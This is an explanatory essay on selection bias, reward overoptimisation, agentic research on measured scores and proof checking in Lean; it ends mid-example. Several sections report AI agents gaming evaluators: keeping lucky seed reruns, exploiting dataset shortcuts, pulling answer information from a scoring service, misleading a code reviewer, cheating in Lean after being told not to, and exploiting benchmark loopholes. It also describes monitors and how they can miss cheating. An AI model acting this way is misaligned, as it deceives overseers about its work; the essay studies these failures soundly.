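The averages include some bad cases. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed large collections of searches for the best training settings. Among searches that found any real improvement, about 60 per cent ended with a choice as good as any setting that had led earlier in the search. In about 10 per cent, the final choice did worse on test data than the first setting tried. The risk is greatest with small datasets.

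### Correcting for luck

The simplest correction is to score the chosen candidate on held-out items, which gives a result that is right on average but still noisy. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh items, using a tenth as much compute as the search. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Many real gains are smaller than 5.7 points, and measuring them would take a few hundred items.

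Another correction, shrinkage, needs no new data. It multiplies the winner's lead over the average by s²/(s² + e²), the share of the variance that comes from real differences. Suppose the fourteen changes to the letter-sorter that ran without crashing averaged 430 correct letters, with a standard deviation of 7, and that the noise had a standard deviation of 5. Real differences then account for 1 − 25/49, or about half, of the variance. The winner's lead of 16 letters shrinks to about 8, which matches the gain the company found on its locked letters.

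Shrinkage does not change which candidate wins if all the tests were equally noisy, but it can if some were less noisy than others. If s is 1 point, a candidate that scores 6 points above average on 100 items has an expected lead of 0.6 points. One that scores 4 points above average on 900 items has an expected lead of 2 points, so it is the better choice.

Shrinkage requires an estimate of how much candidates really differ, which is hard to get from a few noisy scores. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), corrections of this kind are sensitive to starting assumptions, perhaps especially after selection. Shrinkage also does not correct errors that all the candidates share. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items, it removed most of the overstatement on average but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings.

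An agent can also report a range, but an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is too narrow for the winner. If sixteen candidates are equally good and their noise is independent, the winner's interval contains its true score only if no candidate's measured score exceeds its true score by more than the margin of error. Each candidate has a 97.5 per cent chance of meeting that condition, so the probability that all sixteen do is 0.975¹⁶, or about 67 per cent.

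The Bonferroni correction widens the intervals until all sixteen are likely to contain their true values at once. Each then extends 2.95 standard errors either side of the score instead of 1.96, which is wider than necessary when most candidates never came close to winning. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed a method that concentrates on the candidates near the top. Its interval approaches the ordinary one when the winner is far ahead, and it works even when the candidates' errors are related. But the method assumes a fixed list of candidates, while an agent often designs each candidate after seeing how the last one scored. The method also needs the scores of the discarded candidates.

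### Tests that only pass or fail

Some evaluators only accept or reject a candidate, as unit tests do when they check whether a program gives the right output on a few examples. The danger is that a wrong candidate will pass. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's candidates are right, and the test passes 95 per cent of right ones and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 95 of the 100 right ones pass, but so do 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 590 that pass, or about 16 per cent, are right.

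In general, if a share π of the candidates is right and the test passes a share t of right ones and f of wrong ones, then

share of passing candidates that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The number of candidates does not appear in this formula. Trying more candidates produces more right ones and more wrong ones that pass, in the same proportion. An agent that keeps going until a candidate passes has a 95 per cent chance of finding one within 50 attempts, but that candidate has only a 16 per cent chance of being right.

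| Change to the example | Share of passing candidates that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Ten times as many candidates | 16% |
| 10 per cent of candidates are right, not 1 per cent | 68% |
| Test passes 0.5 per cent of wrong candidates, not 5 per cent | 66% |
| Candidates must also pass a second, equally good test | 78% |

The last figure holds only if the two tests make independent mistakes. Running the same unit tests twice would not help, because they would miss the same bugs both times.

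Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* to predict how much a language model gains when another model checks its answers. The limit of that gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The team tested 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per question, and the prediction matched the actual gains more closely as the number of attempts rose. Models gained least from checking their own answers.

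Extra attempts can make results less reliable when some problems are easy and others are hard. Right answers to easy problems tend to come early, so the problems left after many attempts are mostly hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this with programs that had to pass unit tests. They used a much larger set of tests to identify wrong programs that had passed the original ones. When they applied a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero.

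Several of the weaker models in that study could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. The models date from 2024, but the limit applies to any evaluator that sometimes passes wrong answers. If the evaluator never does, as with a perfect proof checker, more attempts can only help.

### When the score and the goal come apart

A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This happens because selection favours whatever raises the score, including features unrelated to the goal.

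*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example without noise. A model gives a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49 per cent of the time, a fair one (0.6) 49 per cent of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2 per cent of the time. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the bad answer has a feature that the proxy wrongly rewards. The table shows the results when an agent generates N answers and picks the one with the highest proxy score.

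| Answers generated | Average proxy score of the pick | Average true quality of the pick | Chance of picking the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

Picking the highest-scoring answer from a few candidates improves quality, because the proxy correctly scores good answers above fair ones. With many more candidates, the highest-scoring answer is the rare one that the proxy overrates, so true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

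Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern at OpenAI. They studied reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which ones people prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the people, and smaller ones learned from its preferences. The researchers then used the small models as proxies, either to pick the best of n answers or to train a language model. As they pushed the proxy score up, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best of n, it followed the curve

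R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model normally produces, and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks when d reaches α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000.

Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall in the true score. When both quantities follow bell curves, a higher measured score never implies a lower expected true score, because s²/(s² + e²) is never negative. Gao and colleagues point out that the true score can fall only if the noise is of a less usual kind or the proxy goes wrong in some other way.

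*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a later survey, describes the rise and fall as consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward climbed during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model's answers became longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

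Improving the proxy delays the problem, but the benefit grows slowly with more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K measures how hard the agent optimises it. Once K exceeds ln M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40 per cent.

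The corrections for luck do not help here. In the example with three answers, fresh data scored by the same proxy would still give the bad answer 0.64, and the confidence interval around that score would be narrow but irrelevant. Stopping the search early does help, but knowing when to stop requires at least some measurements of what people actually want.

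## What happens when agents optimise a measured score?

In two 2026 studies, researchers at Anthropic let teams of agents work for days to raise a score, then tested the winning methods on data and models not used in the search. In April, the agents far outscored two human researchers, but one of their best methods made no clear difference to a production model. In August, with stricter safeguards, the gains carried over to new tests and larger models. Some agents cheated in both studies.

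### Nine agents and one number

Wen and colleagues ran the April study on the problem described earlier, in which agents must train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Both models were small (Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat), so a training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

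PGR = (A − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's accuracy, A is the strong model's accuracy after training with the agents' method, and C is its accuracy after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as it would with correct labels. If W were 60 per cent and C were 80 per cent (invented figures), a PGR of 0.23 would mean that A was 64.6 per cent, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean that A was 79.4 per cent.

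Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then started with the researchers' code for those methods. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and get back a PGR. In five more days they reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports that a team of agents without separate starting directions still reached almost three times the human score.

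The agents had far more working time than the two people, who were tuning published methods rather than inventing new ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can raise this kind of score substantially, but weak evidence that they are better researchers than people given the same amount of time.

The 0.97 is also a selection score, because the scoring service used the test data and the agents could keep whatever did well on it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set. However, the methods' complexity rose early in the search and then levelled off while the score kept climbing, so the agents were not simply adding more and more tricks to fit that data.

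### Trying the methods elsewhere

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to the new tasks of judging whether mathematical solutions and code were correct. The only change they allowed was retuning each method's settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the best human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgement before training, and that judgement was much poorer for code than for mathematics.

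A harder test applied one of the methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates when the weak teacher's labels are likely to be wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's preference between the two answers, and trains on the corrected labels. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic called this the agents' most effective method in its announcement, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

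According to Wen and colleagues, the model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they measured those preferences badly by asking for an immediate choice between A and B instead of letting the model reason first. A single trial of one method can't show that the others would fail too. But the explanation fits the failure on code, where the method also needed a useful signal from the strong model and didn't get one. The researchers conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, so a method transfers only where the same features are present.

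### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents raised their PGR without solving the problem. In the mathematics and coding data, they found shortcuts, patterns that pointed to the right answers without the weak teacher. The team had removed the shortcuts it knew about, but the agents found so many others that the team kept both tasks out of the main search. Agents also deliberately exploited the winner's curse by retraining models with many random seeds, keeping the luckiest result and building on it. Some obtained information about the correct answers from the scoring service.

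None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one gap, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries, so the main result does not depend on them unless some went unnoticed.

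Researchers often look for shortcuts with an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source or of a different kind. The April study had such data for every task, including harder programming problems than those used in training, yet methods that exploited shortcuts in mathematics and code still passed. A shortcut fails such a test only if the new data lacks the pattern it relies on. If the letter-sorter recognised complaints by the web form that most complainants used, it would also do well on letters from another branch that used the same form.

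The agents' scores also included the out-of-distribution data, so that data was no longer independent of their choices. Wen and colleagues recommend that agents work on several datasets during the search and that researchers test the results on new ones.

### Several benchmarks and a hidden one

The August study by Chen and colleagues followed much of this advice. Its teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to remove ten faults, one at a time, from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each team's score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

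share achieved = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

It then took the geometric mean of the n shares, which is the nth root of their product. A method that achieves 60 per cent on each of three benchmarks scores 60. One that achieves 90, 90 and 1 per cent scores only 20, although its ordinary average is also about 60. A method that brings no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

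The researchers added several other safeguards:

- **A separate evaluator.** Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions. A program that they could not access then tested the model on examples they never saw.
- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents' instructions did not mention it, and their score did not include it.
- **A paper before the results.** The agent had to describe its method, data and reasons before training. The system then froze the text, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the outcome.
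- **Code review.** One monitor, built on Opus 4.8, looked for banned steps such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. Another compared the code with the paper. Changing the code cancelled the approval.

For all ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested each chosen method in two more ways. The improvements held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also held for almost every fault in audits with a tool called Petri. In these audits, one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. The audits are particularly useful evidence because nobody used them to choose a method.

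Optimising for several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. When a team optimised for only one benchmark of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that a model processes), its best method achieved 71 per cent of the possible improvement on that benchmark. On two others, it achieved −12 and 2 per cent. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised for a different benchmark. All three improved their own scores, but the average change on benchmarks they had not optimised for was close to zero.

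### Better scores and safer models

The researchers also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, using 100 three-turn conversations per method. The table shows average ratings for two of the faults, from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
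| Better than about a tenth of methods | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| At the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard made the models much safer than those at the bottom did, but the top methods added little further improvement. For deception, the gap between the middle and top methods was well within the margin of error. The score was therefore good at identifying poor methods but not much use for picking the best of the decent ones. The comparison covered only eight methods, so the pattern may not hold more widely. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks beyond a certain point, that such small models may already be about as safe as they can get, or that the gains may continue too slowly to detect.

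A second experiment shows that an agent can follow the rules and still raise the score in the wrong way. Twelve agents spent a week working on GLM-4-32B, a larger model. Their score combined Petri ratings for ten kinds of unsafe behaviour, including deception, misinformation and harassment. The highest-scoring submission reached 48, but the evaluator rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed this check. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6.

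A model can easily look safer by refusing more requests. The researchers expected agents to find this shortcut, so they added the check. Without the check, the agents would have recommended a model that scored more than twice as high but was less helpful to ordinary users.

The check on general abilities in the main experiment was much weaker. It rejected a method only if the trained model was clearly worse than the original at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Because each test had only a few hundred questions, a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. With all ten reported methods, the trained models scored lower at following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten suggests that the methods did weaken this ability.

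### How much cheating the monitors found

After the runs, another monitor read the records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. The reviewers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned step. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

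Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, with a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a method the researchers reported.

The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the monitors could catch only cheating they recognised, and they were Claude models like the agents. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent might manipulate the scoring or choose its evidence more carefully. We also can't tell from the 2.4 per cent rate whether the safeguards reduced cheating, because the April study gave no comparable rate.

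### What the comparison with people left out

The August study also compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The team faithfully implemented each idea, training the model three times each time. For all seven faults, the best agent method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass the human score.

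The researchers were at a serious disadvantage because they had to submit their ideas without running an experiment, while the agents could learn from each result and try again. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general abilities. A first test run would have revealed these problems, and the researchers might then have fixed them. The winner's curse also inflated the agents' score.

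Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine the results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid the researchers $150 an hour, so this division of labour could be economical even if people had better ideas on average.

The study included a trial closer to production than the April one. In about 60 hours, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score in a Petri audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But here the agent had optimised the Petri score itself, so this is a selection score. The trial also covered only ten faults, and neither study tested whether the improvements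 would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### The gap between validation and test scores

In both Anthropic studies, people built the evaluator. In much machine-learning work, an agent has to set aside some of its own data for validation and use its scores on that data to choose a final solution. MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, lets researchers measure how much lower an agent scores when it chooses poorly. The agent sees only its validation scores, but the benchmark scores its submissions on hidden test data, so researchers can compare the submission the agent chose with the one that scored best on the test.

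*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, by Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta (2025), reports that choosing solutions by test score rather than validation score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap partly to agents gaming their own reported scores and partly to reuse of the same validation data. Programming errors also widened the gap. In some runs, a bug in the agent's evaluation code produced a perfect validation score, which no later solution could beat.

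The remedy described earlier was to score every candidate on the same hidden data. On the competitions' leaderboards, the chosen solution ranked only about 4 percentile points behind the best candidate after 24 hours, and the gap narrowed slightly by 72 hours.

A newer comparison suggests that strong agents can keep the gap small by working in one continuous session. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested the model GLM 5.2 for 24 hours per competition. When separate sessions each produced one solution and the system picked the one with the highest validation score, its choice fell 6.8 percentile points short of the best solution. With a single long session, the gap was 1.9 points. This is probably because an agent reuses the same validation code within a session, which makes its scores comparable, while separate sessions may divide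 the data differently.

Adding agents widened the gap again. The table shows average percentiles across 14 competitions. A percentile of 70 means beating 70 per cent of the human entries.

| Set-up | Agents' own choice | Best submission by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Three agents working separately | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three agents that could message each other | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

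The best solution from the three separate agents was better than the single agent's best, but about half of that advantage disappeared when the system had to choose without the test scores. Letting the agents exchange messages made the choice much worse. The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, but the drop in the chosen score in the last row is harder to explain that way.

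No agent could close these gaps entirely, because the winner in the comparison is picked using the test data, so its score partly reflects luck that an agent could not foresee. The figures also show no simple trend since 2025, because the studies used different models, competitions and measures. The nearest match to Toledo and colleagues' 9 to 13 points is the 4.7-point gap in medal rate for Brilliantov and colleagues' single agent on the 14 competitions.

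*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* explores a way to detect overfitting to the validation data by checking whether an agent's strategy can be compressed. A short description can't hold many details specific to one validation set, so a strategy that works only when described in full is more suspect.

Some recent agents set up their own held-out tests when they train models. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a November benchmark in which agents build other agents, Claude Opus 5.5 compared several versions of its model on 56 held-out tasks and submitted the one from training step 98 rather than the final one from step 111. GPT-6.1 Sol used 26 held-out tasks and chose the version from update 60 of 81. Claude Opus 5 submitted its last version, and its score was within noise of the others.

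The careful choice may have made little difference because versions from the same training run are often similar. A test of 26 tasks is also too small to tell them apart, since the standard error of a success rate near 50 per cent would be about 10 points.

### How strong agents are when success is measurable

Agents have become very capable at research tasks with a clear score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's November measurements of models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks,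 models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

Better models also make people faster at such work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the experiment covered only one task, with an unusually clear measure of success.

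Results are weaker when the work calls for judgement, although METR found improvement there too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. This failure is a particular problem for automated research if, as Wen and colleagues expect, the main bottleneck in alignment research shifts from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

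## When a solution can be checked exactly, is anything left to doubt?

Proof checkers already give mathematicians an evaluator that agents can optimise without overfitting. In autumn 2026, agents used them to settle problems that had been open for decades. The main remaining doubt is whether the agent proved what people had in mind. Proofs in ordinary language are less certain, because the language models that judge them let some wrong ones through.

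### How a proof checker works

The best-known checker is Lean. Leonardo de Moura began developing it at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that computer code is correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theoretical computer scientists.

In programming, a type is a kind of object, such as "whole number" or "list of names". Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. To prove "if A, then B", an agent writes a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove that a number with some property exists, it supplies a number and a proof that the number has the property. A small program called the kernel then checks that the proof has the type given by the statement, much as a compiler rejects code that multiplies a name by a date.

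The agent's reliability doesn't affect the result. The agent may have guessed, copied or misunderstood its own argument, but the kernel checks only the finished proof. In the earlier calculation for pass-or-fail tests, the rate at which wrong candidates pass is now zero, so every candidate that passes is right, however rare right ones are.

The disadvantage of a Lean proof is its length, because it must include the obvious steps that a human author would skip. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 129 pages. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents produced the first complete Lean version in 11 days, in 13 million lines. But checking a proof by hand is slow. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, reviewers of Wiles's first attempt needed two months to find a critical gap, and Wiles then spent a year closing it.

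### What a person still has to read

To trust the result, someone has to read the theorem's statement, but not the 13 million lines that lead up to it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this statement is the only line of Lean people wrote in the project. A program called a comparator confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. The statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check it in a minute. The agents also wrote many definitions, but a mistake in one of those could only have prevented them from finishing the proof, not made the final theorem false.

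Even a one-line statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone asks an agent for a counterexample and gets this:

```
theorem fermat_was_wrong :
    ∃ a b c n : Nat, n > 2 ∧ a^n + b^n = c^n :=
  ⟨0, 1, 1, 3, by decide⟩
```

The second line states that there are natural numbers a, b, c and n with n greater than 2 and aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The third line proves this with the example 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean correctly accepts the proof, because the statement is true. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers. Lean does not check whether the theorem's name matches its statement. If the statement also required a and b to be positive, no agent could prove it.

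Definitions can cause the same trouble less visibly. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. One of the blog's readers pointed out that a wrong or contradictory definition in Lean can make everything built on it wrong, while a mistake in a Python program may cause a tolerable bug.

A reader also needs to know what the proof assumes. Lean users can declare any statement an axiom, or write "sorry" where a proof is missing, and then use that statement in later proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Mathlib uses three standard axioms, and the Fermat proof uses no others.

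The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Yet Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean*, a public collection of Lean files, offers a "machine-verified proof" that P ≠ NP. The files contain no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but they declare two axioms. A successful check would therefore show only that the conclusion follows from those two assumptions as written, which would not prove that P ≠ NP.

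A file can also avoid extra axioms and still prove less than its title suggests. Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, asked a Lean forum for comments on a proposed solution to the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics. The solution had no added axioms and no "sorry". Its final theorem states that objects meeting certain conditions exist. Whether this has anything to do with the physicists' problem depends on how Washburn defined those conditions, and the kernel cannot check that connection.

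The kernel could have a bug. Readers of the blog thought such bugs appear only in contrived examples, but one suspected that a swarm of agents might find and exploit one. This worry is fair because the agents in the Anthropic studies found gaps in the scoring that no researcher had predicted. The Next Web reports that when Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, 14 per cent cheated after being told not to. A good defence is to run the proof through a second, independently written checker, since a false proof would then need a bug in each checker to pass. Anthropic did this for Fermat's Last Theorem with a checker called nanoda.

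### The theorems of November 2026

On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released a different one about six hours later. Leslie Valiant posed the problem in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. Both use every product that takes one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the rest. There are fast methods for calculating the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent.

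Anthropic's model proved that none exists, at least among methods that use only addition and multiplication. For an n × n grid, they need at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

steps for large n, where logarithms are to base 2 and c is a positive constant. The right-hand side is n raised to a power that itself keeps growing, so it eventually overtakes n², n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power of n.

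NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that no human mathematician had checked this proof when Anthropic released it. This hardly matters for the logic, because the proof had passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). But Anthropic warns in its documentation that Lean certifies only the statements encoded in the files, which might not capture everything in the accompanying paper. A reader therefore has to check the definitions of the permanent, of a circuit and of the classes VP and VNP, which takes more expertise than checking the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

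A day later, OpenAI's model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations for large n. The proof that no method can do fundamentally better covers circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide the entries. Computational Complexity points out that it does not cover circuits that work on the individual bits of the numbers, for which a faster method remains possible. VP ≠ VNP has the same limit and does not settle P versus NP. Both theorems are certain, but someone who knows only their headlines could easily think they prove more than they do.

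Another example is OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its model proved that a fluid initially at rest, driven by a smooth outside force, can develop a singularity, a point where the flow stops being smooth, in a finite time. According to OpenAI, this establishes statements C and D in the official description of the problem, and so resolves it. Two other statements, A and B, concern whether a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth.

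### What outside experts contributed

The Yang–Mills problem shows how much work can go into the statement. Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's model finished a proof in ordinary language on 9 September. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* records that the company waited for the Lean version, completed on 16 October, before announcing the result.

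OpenAI also asked five physicists, led by David Gross, to assess the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They accepted the proof on 10 November, although they wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. They could accept it without claiming to understand it fully because Lean had checked the reasoning. They were unusually well qualified to judge whether the code matched the problem. Arthur Jaffe had written the official description of the problem with Edward Witten, and Michael Douglas had already worked on expressing the standard requirements for a quantum field theory in Lean. The first version of that work, by Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), relied on some unproved assumptions,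 which later versions proved or avoided.

The theorem is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, still open, is to show that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it has no massless particles.

One critic disputes even the first half. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on the same physics blog, argues that the result is a "weak existence" proof. The official description excludes such proofs unless other techniques establish further properties of the theory, such as the mass gap and the standard axioms. The committee's acceptance is substantial evidence against this objection, since one of its members helped write that description. But more checking by computer cannot settle the dispute, because it is about whether the theorem deserves its name, not whether it is true.

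Lean also does not check whether a proof gives proper credit to earlier work. OpenAI's proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee objected that this earlier human work had not received proper credit. The commentator Vidmar made a similar point about an earlier set of ten OpenAI proofs, where Lean verified every step but could not check whether somebody else had already written the arguments. Scientific American (2026) quotes the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio, who wants OpenAI held to the same academic standards as everyone else.

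Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a theorem in quantum information but left a stronger version open. OpenAI's model has since proved that version, starting from where Yuen's paper left off. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but he expects to need some time to digest it. Computational Complexity argues that people read proofs mainly to learn techniques for proving other things. A proof that nobody has understood cannot yet serve that purpose, even if it is certainly correct.

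The readable version of a proof may also differ from the one that Lean checked. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not match OpenAI's paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is still proved, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

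### Exact scores for programs

Agents that search for programs or constructions often have an evaluator that takes exact measurements, such as a program's running time or a construction's size. But this evaluator is usually written for one project, whereas a proof checker applies fixed rules that thousands of people rely on. If the evaluator has a gap, an agent can score highly by exploiting it.

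In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, reported that some of the graphics-processor code written by its AI CUDA Engineer ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Outside programmers soon tested the code and found that one supposedly very fast program was about three times slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the test handled memory. The flaw let it avoid the check for correct output in some cases, so the test had accurately timed a program that didn't do the required work.

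*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao, describes the same problem with AlphaEvolve. In what the paper calls a "cheating phenomenon", the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the mathematical problem. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere.

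An invented example shows how this can fail completely. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(100πx)

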